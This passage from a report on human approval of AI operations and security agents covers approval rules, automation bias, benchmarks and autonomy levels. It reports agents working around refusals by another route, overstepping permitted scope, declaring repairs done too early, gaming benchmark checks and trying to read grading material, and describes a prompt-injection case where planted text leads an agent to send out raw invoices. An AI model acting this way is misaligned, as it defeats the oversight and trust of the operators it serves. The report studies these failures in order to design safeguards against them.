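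| Change a database's structure | All users of the application | Medium to high | Often only from a backup | One approver, after a rehearsal |
| Delete a volume | Permanent loss of data | Low | Only from a backup | Two approvers, or forbid it |
| Delete an audit log | Loss of evidence | High, since agents rarely need to | None | Forbid it; two people if the law or storage requires it |

Published designs differ in which actions need approval. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security operations centres, lets an agent quarantine an inbox once a second agent has checked its reasoning, but requires an analyst's approval to disconnect any computer. The paper classes disconnection as irreversible. Requiring approval seems too strict for a laptop, which staff can usually reconnect within minutes, and Microsoft's product isolates laptops without it. Approval makes more sense for a server that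 thousands of people use.

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), which covers repairs to data pipelines, always requires a person to approve production deployments, changes to a database's structure and anything that deletes data. It suggests that the agent should often only recommend such actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, is stricter. In production, the agent can read freely, needs approval for every change and can't delete anything. In development, it can make changes on its own but needs approval for deletions.

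### Who sets the rule and who may approve

The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent that rated its own actions could avoid approval by labelling a deletion as routine.

Individual users are also a poor choice to set the approval rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users have the strongest reason to remove the prompts, because the prompts interrupt them. The owner of the affected system should therefore set the rule, and changing it should also require approval.

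An approver should know the system and have permission to carry out the action themselves. Without that permission check, a junior employee could use the agent to do something they aren't allowed to do, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The person who gave the agent its task can approve a low-risk action such as a restart, but someone else should approve riskier actions, because the requester already believes the task is a good idea.

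Some actions need a second approver, such as deleting the only copy of some data, erasing an audit log, or removing the agent's permission boundary. If two people each miss 20% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, but 20% still get through if the second person approves whatever the first has approved. Each approver should therefore decide before seeing the other's answer. Few such actions are urgent, so a request at night can usually wait until a second person is at work.

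The Australian Signals Directorate suggests approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by several agents plus a person when they are high. Adding agents costs little and is fast, but agents that run on the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two engineers.

The gateway should treat a refusal as covering the result as well as the particular command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another path after a refusal. For example, if an engineer refuses to let an agent delete a volume, the agent might try to empty it instead.

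### When nobody answers

Silence should never count as approval for an action that staff can't undo. The system in *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) halts the task and saves it as "pending approval", so it keeps waiting even if the software restarts. When Claude Code runs without a user present, repeated refusals by its automatic checks end the process because there is nobody to ask, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

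Waiting indefinitely for approval is also dangerous, because a drain that was safe at 3 a.m. may be unsafe at the evening peak, when someone finally opens the request. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, each approval covers one exact call and expires. Unanswered requests should expire too. A sensible sequence is to alert a second engineer after a few minutes, then cancel the request and have the agent check the situation again before asking again.

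The right default when nobody responds depends on the action, and someone has to choose it before the alarm. If an analyst doesn't confirm a laptop's isolation within an hour, the operator could have the software release the laptop, or keep it isolated if the evidence of ransomware is strong.

### What the approver must see

An approver can't judge a request that says only "apply the recommended network fix". The example below shows what a useful request would contain.

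| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact command | Allow connections on port 5432 |
| Target | From the shop's application servers to its production orders database |
| Predicted effect | The shop can take orders again; no outside address gains access |
| Evidence and its source | 312 connection errors since 14:02, from the monitoring system; a colleague removed the rule at 14:01, from the change log |
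| Way back | Remove the rule, which takes seconds |

The sources matter because an agent can make a false remedy look credible, as in the telemetry experiments. A change log that outsiders can't write to deserves more trust than an error message containing a visitor's text. The software should take the command and target from the call it will run, because the agent's description may be wrong.

Approval can fail because the user has turned prompts off or because a prompt doesn't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command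 in the script.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to give approvers better information. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests from a simulated office agent, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

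| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

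Showing people more information cut the number of bad approvals by more than half and roughly doubled the time per decision. The last step, adding the statement, may not have helped, because a test with 20 people per screen can't rule out that it had no benefit. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests, although half of the requests they saw were malicious. Real approvers see far fewer malicious requests and may be less alert.

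The statement of the combined effect also has to be accurate. In a separate test, the software that works out these effects detected 107 of 120 violations, and an approver who relied on it could easily miss the other 13.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. It takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate.

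A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers approve out of habit. If 2% of requests were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so it doesn't show that users trust the agent. To tell attention from habit, someone has to check what reviewers do when a request is dangerous.

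Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands at approval prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user in "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands.

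The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have been less careful than an engineer responsible for a live database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it ran the study to support a change to its own product. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same for all the testers.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

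People seem to be more critical of plans than of individual permission requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejected plans were probably turned down over taste or design, but the rejections show that users read the plans. An operations agent could ask a person to approve a whole repair plan, provided that the gateway then limited the agent to that plan.

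Fewer prompts would also help if fatigue is the problem. A sandbox can reduce their number because the agent has to ask only before acting outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that restricting which files and servers Claude Code could reach cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The reduction would probably be smaller for an operations agent, because repairing a live service means acting outside a sandbox.

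It is less clear whether people use the time saved to review actions more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

- People who had to approve every action accepted 40.3% of the requests that overreached.
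- People who saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged accepted 46.1%.
- People who wrote their own standing rules, and saw about 11 prompts on average, accepted 66.8%.

People in the last group mostly chose the rule "ask me", which left the decisions for later. They also saw only the actions their rules sent to them, and Yan assigned some of them to that group without randomising, so the gap may be partly an artefact. The session took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up. Still, the results give no evidence that a shorter queue by itself makes people stricter.

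### Automation bias among security analysts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes following wrong advice from overlooking a problem the system didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that requires one click to approve but a written reason to refuse would therefore encourage bad approvals.

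The best evidence from security work is a randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) recruited 167 professional analysts to sort 25 reported emails each. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and its reasons, and the remaining 59 got the emails in the order the agent had set, without knowing an agent was involved.

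The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two false verdicts to each queue, each with a plausible explanation. One labeled a malicious email "not malicious", and the other labeled a harmless email "malicious". Analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdicts missed 46% of those malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group.

The false alarms had no clear effect. Analysts who saw them wrongly called the email malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% in the control group. Bono concludes that analysts don't simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts. The data are consistent with that, but a group of 56 with one false alarm each is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

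The analysts had reason to trust the agent's "not malicious" verdicts. Bono had told them that these were 95% correct, which was true of their queue, and seeing the verdicts raised their accuracy on harmless emails from 65% to 86%. But an approver's job is to catch the rare exception, and the analysts were much worse at catching malicious emails that the agent had labeled harmless. Bono proposes letting the agent close the emails it labels harmless, as Microsoft's product does, because human review adds little there. An operator could also conclude that those emails need a different check, such as having an analyst examine a random sample without seeing the verdicts.

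Other evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks from their own work found a much weaker bias or none. Many of the other studies used online workers who were paid to finish quickly. Bono's trial doesn't fit that pattern because it found a large effect among professionals doing a familiar task.

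*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion used in a real security operations centre. In seven tickets, the companion drafted a verdict of "malicious" but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. In one of these, the companion was clearly wrong because it had mistaken malware mentioned in an alert's reference material for malware on the computer in question. Human review succeeded here, but the error was a false alarm, which analysts in Bono's trial also resisted. Counting disagreements would miss any case in which the companion wrongly called an attack harmless and the analyst agreed.

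In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security practitioners ranked over-reliance above hallucination as a concern. The research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests reducing over-reliance by having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Explanations are a less dependable remedy because they can increase over-reliance unless they are easy to check. An approval screen could show the evidence first and the agent's conclusion only after the approver has given a view, although that would be too slow for routine requests.

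### Reviewing 200 requests or the 20 riskiest

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a shift and four of them (2%) are harmful. If a tired reviewer looks at all 200 and catches half of the harmful ones, two still get through.

Alternatively, software could rank the requests by risk and send only the top 20 to a careful reviewer, while the other 180 run without approval. Let s be the share of wrong requests that end up in the top 20, and c the share of those that the reviewer catches. The number of harmful actions that get through is

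4 × (1 − s × c).

This is less than two whenever s × c is greater than 0.5. If the reviewer catches 90%, meeting that condition requires the ranking to put at least 56% of the wrong requests in the top 20.

| Wrong requests in the top 20 | Share of those caught | Harmful actions per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 90% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 75% | 90% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.4 |
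| 75% | 50% (no more careful than before) | 2.5 |

The last row is the weak point of the argument for fewer approvals. Yan's participants didn't become stricter with fewer prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even when fresh. To catch 90%, reviewers would need expertise, better information and more time. They would have the time, since 200 decisions at 33 seconds each take 110 minutes, or five and a half minutes for each of 20 requests. People caught about 76% of bad requests with the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. At that rate, the ranking would have to find 66% of the mistakes.

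Counting harmful actions also gives them all equal weight. In the table's second row, the careful reviewer lets through slightly more mistakes than the tired one, but they are less serious. If a mistake in the top 20 costs $50,000 and any other costs $1,000, the tired reviewer's two misses cost $51,000 on average, while the careful reviewer's cost $12,000 because the careful reviewer catches nearly all the $50,000 mistakes.

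A classifier could check the other 180 requests. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With a similar classifier, about 0.5 harmful actions would get through per shift in the second row, instead of 2.2. This estimate is optimistic, since the 52 cases came from coding and the true miss rate could be as high as 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user.

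### Safeguard or ritual?

Engineers who run infrastructure largely want to keep human approval. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed developers about the AI tools they would like, and the 101 who answered about infrastructure wanted help with alerts and diagnosis but not unsupervised changes to production. One doubted that an agent would have enough background and history to make the right decision. Anthropic argues that its classifier outperforms ordinary users, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

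There is a good case for requiring human approval. An approver can supply facts missing from the telemetry, and a reviewer who catches only one bad deletion in seven still prevents some disasters. An approval step also forces the agent to stop and state exactly what it intends to do, which gives conventional software another chance to check the plan.

Critics reply that an approval step nobody takes seriously can be worse than none. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* uses Anthropic's 93% figure to argue that many approvals aren't meaningful reviews. An organisation may give an agent more power because a person approves each step, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Meta's spokesperson, for example, pointed to the engineer who had followed the AI's advice. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) holds that responsibility stays with the organisation,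 and warns that staff who rarely do the work themselves lose practice. As a result, an engineer who has only approved drains for two years may no longer notice a bad one.

Approval is a safeguard when the approver has ten minutes, clear evidence and the authority to say no, but an approver who gets 200 commands without supporting evidence during other work mostly gives the operator someone to hold responsible after an incident. An operator can test its approval process by planting harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many staff reject, as Anthropic did. In Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025), Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso Security similarly recommends training exercises with deliberately misleading AI output. If staff catch few of the test requests, the operator should improve the approval process or narrow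 the agent's permissions, and shouldn't count the approvals as protection.

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when necessary, instead of approving each action. According to Anthropic figures cited by Resilient Cyber, experienced Claude Code users, who often turn on automatic approval, interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. This approach suits slow work that staff can reverse, but it would not have saved the volume at PocketOS, which was deleted in nine seconds.

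### When waiting is dangerous

During an attack, D in the earlier rule can exceed everything the approval gate might save, so in the table of ten actions the agent isolates a laptop first and an analyst confirms afterwards. The isolation at QNET took two minutes, and an analyst might have done no more than open the request in that time.

Outages also put pressure on approval gates, because the quickest repair may weaken security. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes opening a cloud firewall rule to restore a service. The change might work, but it could also expose the service to the internet and hide the real fault. Even during an outage, the system in the paper's design refuses the request, passes it to a person, or carries it out through a separate component that checks a certificate for that action.

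Engineers still need a way to act without approval when the usual approvers are unreachable or the approval system is down. This is often called break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm. Typically, a few named people have an emergency account that bypasses normal approvals, alerts colleagues as soon as anyone uses it and expires after an hour or so. Someone else then reviews everything done with it. The account must also keep working if a security product disables all the others, as Defender did in Enriquez's test.

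Only people should be able to use the override. An agent trying to restore a service has a strong incentive to treat its situation as an emergency, and an outsider can create an emergency by causing errors. If the agent can't get an answer in time, it can still take the mildest permitted step, such as limiting incoming traffic, and keep trying to reach someone.

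## How well do they work, and when may they act alone?

Before removing an approval gate, an operator needs to know how often the agent would be right without it. Most published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In an operations benchmark, researchers break a test system, let an agent work on it, and then check the system's condition.

### What counts as a repair

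Much of this testing goes back to two benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into applications running on Kubernetes. Early scores were low. In *ITBench*, Jha reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the scenarios about keeping services running.

Agents could also pass these tests without repairing anything. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) notes that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and that ITBench accepts one when the alert clears. According to *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a loop that keeps restarting containers can therefore pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without removing the fault.

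SREGym has 90 problems and counts a repair only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, did best overall, both diagnosing and repairing the fault correctly in 60.7% of runs. STRATUS, which undoes its failed repairs, made the most working repairs (78.5%), but often after misdiagnosing the fault. Depending on the agent, between 22% and 62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a working repair. Some agents kept trying until something worked, and others applied a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom.

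The agents did much worse on unfamiliar faults. Claude Code's success rate was 60.8% on 34 problems from the older benchmarks but 28.2% on 13 problems of new kinds. In one of the new problems, a disk sometimes failed to read data. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never suggested checking the disk. Harmless background disturbances also made every agent's diagnoses less accurate, because the agents tended to blame the first anomaly they found.

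Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests diagnosis alone. When it launched in May 2026, leading models scored below 50%.

### Scores of newer models

Incident-Arena, from October 2026, has 20 tasks and stricter rules. The service must recover while users' requests keep arriving, and the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. A run also fails if the agent damages protected data or changes anything outside its permitted scope. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, passing about 64% of runs at its best setting. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59%, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 44% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 26% for Grok 4.7. With only 20 tasks, the gap between the top two models is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

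*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on 12 tasks, partly because an incomplete repair earns partial credit. Claude Fable 5 averaged 89.2% but completed only 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Across all 18 combinations of model and software, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. The cleanup checks came from only two tasks, so the last figure may not be typical. A common lapse was to restore the service but leave the incident marked as open.

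The lowest scores come from SRE-Marathon, where faults keep arriving and overlap. Tian and colleagues gave points for grouping related alerts, finding the cause and repairing it, and the best agent scored 41.3 out of 100. Conventional rules with no language model came second with 33.5. No agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. The conditions were severe, since the test removed each fault after only four to twelve minutes, and the researchers used inexpensive models. Even so, an operator might reasonably ask whether an agent does better than a good set of rules.

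| Benchmark | What counts as success | Are harmful side effects penalised? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | Fault removed, system healthy | Not separately | 60.7% diagnosed and repaired |
| SRE-Marathon | Alerts grouped, cause found, fault repaired in time | One forbidden operation halves the score; other overreach counts separately | 41.3 out of 100 |
| InfraBench | Share of checks passed, including restart and cleanup | Some damage fails a check; a separate audit covers risky commands | 89.2% average, 77.8% perfect |
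| Incident-Arena | Service recovers under load and the repair lasts | Yes, any change outside the permitted scope fails the run | About 64% |

Few of these studies compare the systems with people. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, the database benchmark DBA-Bench, in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### Repairs that go too far

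In about 15% of Incident-Arena's 3,000 runs, the agent changed something it had no permission to change. More than half of those changes affected a part of the system other than the faulty one.

Agents often failed even after finding the right repair. In 1,638 runs the agent made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In half of the failures, the agent declared success too early, for example while a queue of delayed work was still clearing. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, for example by correcting a connection limit and then raising it too far. When the agent made no further changes after completing the repair, 70% of runs passed, compared with 53% when it kept making changes. For eight of the models, going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

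Conventional software could prevent some of these failures by deciding when the service has recovered and blocking further changes in the meantime.

Gao and colleagues looked for dangerous commands in the records of 515 runs, in which agents had full administrator rights. They flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, and 22 of those were attempts to find or read the test's grading material. The other five included deleting a live copy of a database and switching off a security control on seven machines. The audit didn't cover every command reliably, so the real number may be higher.

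Vague instructions make overreach much more common. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 routine tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, and varied the wording of each. The agents did not need approval to act. Depending on the agent, 27% to 46% of all runs affected the wrong object or went further than the task required. Among runs in which the agent acted, 68% were fully correct when the instruction named the exact target, compared with 9% when it used the vaguest wording, such as "the old one".

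The potential damage from a mistake made almost no difference to how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the target was isolated and in 64.0% when it was shared or in production. They exceeded the necessary scope most often with shared controls, in 60% of runs involving deployment and traffic and 77% of those involving infrastructure settings and monitoring. The models were relatively small, and stronger ones may respond with questions more often. Still, operators can reduce this risk with little effort by requiring every request to name the exact resource.

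### Sorting security alerts

Benchmarks for security agents mostly test triage, the task of deciding which alerts an analyst needs to see. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms.

Some models appear to do better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but half of the 100 were real attacks, a far higher share than a company would see. In a second set of 35 alerts, it recognised four of the five attacks. Because that sample is so small, the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

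Results are worse when an agent has to find the evidence itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts and let them search the surrounding logs. The designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Agents often treated an empty search result as a sign of safety, although they may have searched in the wrong place. When one agent reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones.

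The researchers then built an agent system in which one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. All the designs used GPT-4.1, so the improvement came from how the work was organised.

But the test was narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two web-server rules that no harmless alert in the sample had triggered. Passing on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of attacks and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have relied on that pattern beforehand, but because of it, the 3.1% figure is weak evidence of performance on subtler attacks.

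Investigating a confirmed break-in is harder still. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten compromised cloud machines, and none found and repaired every problem on any machine. The models dealt well with problems that had raised an alert but often missed intrusions that hadn't.

Few security benchmarks measure the harm an agent does when it responds. *OpenSec* (2026) does, and its tests include misleading evidence from an attacker. GPT-5.2 identified the real threat but also took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of its 40 trials. It checked trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. It would have received an excellent score on a benchmark that counted only detected threats.

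*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated 73 attack cases to compare human review with automatic containment. In the automatic version, the model isolated whatever it classified as malicious with at least 80% confidence and closed whatever it classified as harmless. The rest went to a person.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
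| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The model was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks, partly because it closed some alerts about real attacks as harmless. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against legitimate users or machines. Raising the required confidence to 95% helped only a little, with 1.3 wrongful actions out of 14. An operator might keep most of the speed and miss fewer attacks by letting the model isolate machines but not close alerts.

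### Results from real operations

Google's figures are among the few that come from daily operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident reduced the average time to mitigate it by 10%. Google measured this in an A/B test, which compares incidents with and without the hypotheses, so the hypotheses probably caused the improvement.

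Google also reports a reduction of about 44% from its investigation dashboards, which collect the evidence relevant to an incident on one screen. That figure covers only the incidents the dashboards support, which may be the best understood. Google doesn't describe an A/B test for it, so engineers may have become faster at those incidents for other reasons. In both cases, the AI only supplied information, so the figures don't show whether it can safely change anything.

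AI Operator, the Google agent that does make changes, has handled thousands of incidents. Google doesn't publish how many it resolved correctly or how many it made worse, but gives one example of a correct repair and one in which the agent misdiagnosed the cause.

The best trial involving security staff is the test of Microsoft's phishing agent described earlier. The agent made analysts better at recognising harmless emails but worse at catching attacks it had mislabelled. Comparable trials of agents that repair live systems are lacking.

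In an informal report, *When AI Agents Touch Real Infrastructure*, Bell (2026) describes giving agents access to real cloud accounts and clusters without requiring approval. Some of the results were useful, but one agent wiped a code repository when asked to remove a secret from it. Another got into an endless loop with an automatic deployment tool, each undoing the other's changes. According to Bell, each task began safely and became dangerous without warning from the agent. Bell chose these stories for a talk, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

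### Google's five levels

An autonomy level states which steps a system performs without a person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five, with a condition for each promotion.

| Level | What the software does | What people do | Condition for reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Raises alerts | Everything else | None |
| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Choose the repair and carry it out | The tools exist and engineers use them |
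| L2, partial | Also carries out repairs | Approve each plan | Proposals are reliable and there is a safe way to execute them |
| L3, high | Also acts without approval in defined situations | Handle new or complicated problems | High precision in those situations, with strong safety controls |
| L4, full | Manages whole incidents, changing its approach if a repair fails | Set the limits | It can resolve problems that take several steps |

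Autonomy levels are set for each kind of task, so one agent can have several. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept each repair, and at L3 for minor incidents. The execution gateway can lower a request from L3 to L2 when conditions look risky.

To qualify for L3, an agent has to match what Google's engineers did in past incidents. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software suggests a record of the repair, which the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects. Google tests its agents against recent incidents every night. A proposed rollback counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version.

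Google requires a "statistically significant" success rate before promoting an agent but doesn't give a number. The test measures agreement with the engineer, so an agent that disagrees in 5% of cases gets the same score whether its choices in those cases are harmless alternatives or would cause an outage.

Bilal and colleagues argue that an agent's authority should grow only as fast as the evidence and safeguards behind it. They propose a written contract for each level that lists the permitted tools, the required evidence, the checks that the agent can't bypass, and who has to reverse a bad change. The contract would make a promotion easier to audit, because an operator can't tell from the label "L3" alone which actions the agent may take.

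### Modes and defaults of products on sale

Vendors don't use Google's levels, so the last column below is an approximate translation.

| Product | What it does by default | What customers can change | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Investigates, and asks before changing a resource | An autonomous mode makes changes immediately, except deletions | L2, or L3 in autonomous mode |
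| AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) | Investigates and writes a repair plan | They can enable changes, with approval for each operation | L1, or L2 with changes enabled |
| Microsoft Security Copilot (assistant) | Answers questions and drafts queries and policies | Which data it can read, through each user's permissions | L1 |
| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | Resolves alerts on its own once the customer has set it up | The permissions it receives | L3 for closing alerts |
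| Microsoft Defender attack disruption | Isolates devices and suspends accounts | They can exempt particular devices and users | L3 |
| Darktrace | Acts alone or waits for approval, depending on the customer's settings | The hours, devices and events it may act on | L2 or L3 |

Products that respond to attacks often act without waiting for approval, but the two operations agents ask for permission first. This is partly because an attacker benefits from any delay, and partly because staff can usually reverse an isolation, while a database repair may be much harder to undo.

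Mode names can be misleading, as Defender's "semi" automation levels are. Operators comparing products should therefore check how each one handles a particular action, such as suspending an administrator's account.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has taken 300 actions and none did any harm. If each action has the same probability p of doing harm, independently of the others, the probability of n clean actions in a row is

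(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean actions, the harm rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. At 50 actions a day, that would be one harmful action every two days.

| Clean actions so far | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful actions at 50 a day could be as frequent as |
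|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Five a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |
| 54,750 | 0.0055% | One a year |

The last row represents three years of work at that pace. To show that harm happens less than once in a given period, an agent needs a clean record about three times that long. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the record alone can't show that. If one of the 300 actions had done harm, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

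How long a record an agent needs before it may act alone depends on the action. In the earlier outage example, waiting for approval cost $10,000 and a wrong restart did $5,000 of harm. The wait cost more than the worst mistake, so the operator could allow restarts without any record. Deleting the wrong volume did $2,000,000 of harm. Even if an approver caught every mistake, approval would not be worth the wait once the agent's error rate fell below 0.5%. Showing that the rate is that low takes 600 deletions without a mistake. Most deletions aren't urgent, though, and if waiting costs only $50 of an engineer's time, the agent would need 120,000 deletions without a mistake.

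### Why the real risk may be higher

The 3/n rule assumes independent actions. If an agent restarts the same service 300 times for the same reason, the operator learns little about how it handles other services. Combining different types of action in one total causes a similar problem. If 300 clean actions are spread evenly over ten types, there are only 30 of each, and the bound for each type is about 10%.

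Human approval can also make an agent's record look better than its plans were. If engineers rejected 12 dangerous plans out of 312, the 300 they approved might all have been harmless, but the agent was wrong about 4% of the time. Before promoting an agent from L2 to L3, an operator should count rejected and corrected plans as failures. Staff also have to look for harm that nobody has reported, such as a closed alert that was a real attack.

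A new model may behave differently with the same tools and instructions. Tian and colleagues measured how much errors and delays affected users when an agent responded to faults, compared with leaving the faults alone. With the model Kimi K2.5, the coding agent Codex made the effect on users 32% worse than doing nothing. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it reduced the effect by 14%. The ReAct agent design changed in the opposite direction, reducing the effect by 13% with Kimi but making it slightly worse with Luna. There were few runs, but the results are a good reason not to assume that an agent will perform as well with a new model as it did with the old one.

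Restarting an agent's record with every new model would limit how much evidence of safety the operator could collect. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, an agent that takes 50 actions a day completes about 4,500 between replacements. Even if none caused harm, the operator could rule out only rates above about one harmful action a month. A practical alternative is to test the new model on past incidents, as Google does every night, and require human approval again for its first few hundred real actions. Operators also need to know when the model changes, so they should ask vendors for a fixed version or advance notice.

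Changes to the environment have a similar effect. An agent's record may come from familiar faults, and success rates in SREGym fell by more than half on new kinds of fault. Tian and colleagues also found that the ReAct agent fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, but none in runs with about sixty. The shorter runs differed in other ways, so the heavier workload may not explain the whole drop. A major outage is likely to bring both unfamiliar faults and a heavy workload, so an agent's record from quiet weeks is weak evidence of how it will perform then.

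An agent's clean record is also weak evidence that it can withstand attackers. If nobody has yet planted a false diagnosis in the logs, the record doesn't show whether the agent would accept one.

### Should agents repair minor incidents unaided?

Google already lets AI Operator repair minor incidents without approval. It argues mainly that AI-written code will greatly increase the number of changes, and that engineers can't keep up if they have to approve every routine repair. Waiting for approval also prolongs outages, and people who approve many requests catch few of the bad ones. Google therefore considers tested limits in conventional software a better protection for a live system than a tired engineer.

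In the Darktrace survey described earlier, most security professionals said that AI in their operations centre needed human approval before acting. Ji and colleagues accept full autonomy when a task affects one clearly bounded object, but want a person to stay involved when an agent works on shared systems such as deployment and traffic. Many of the "minor" repairs that operators would like to automate involve such shared systems.

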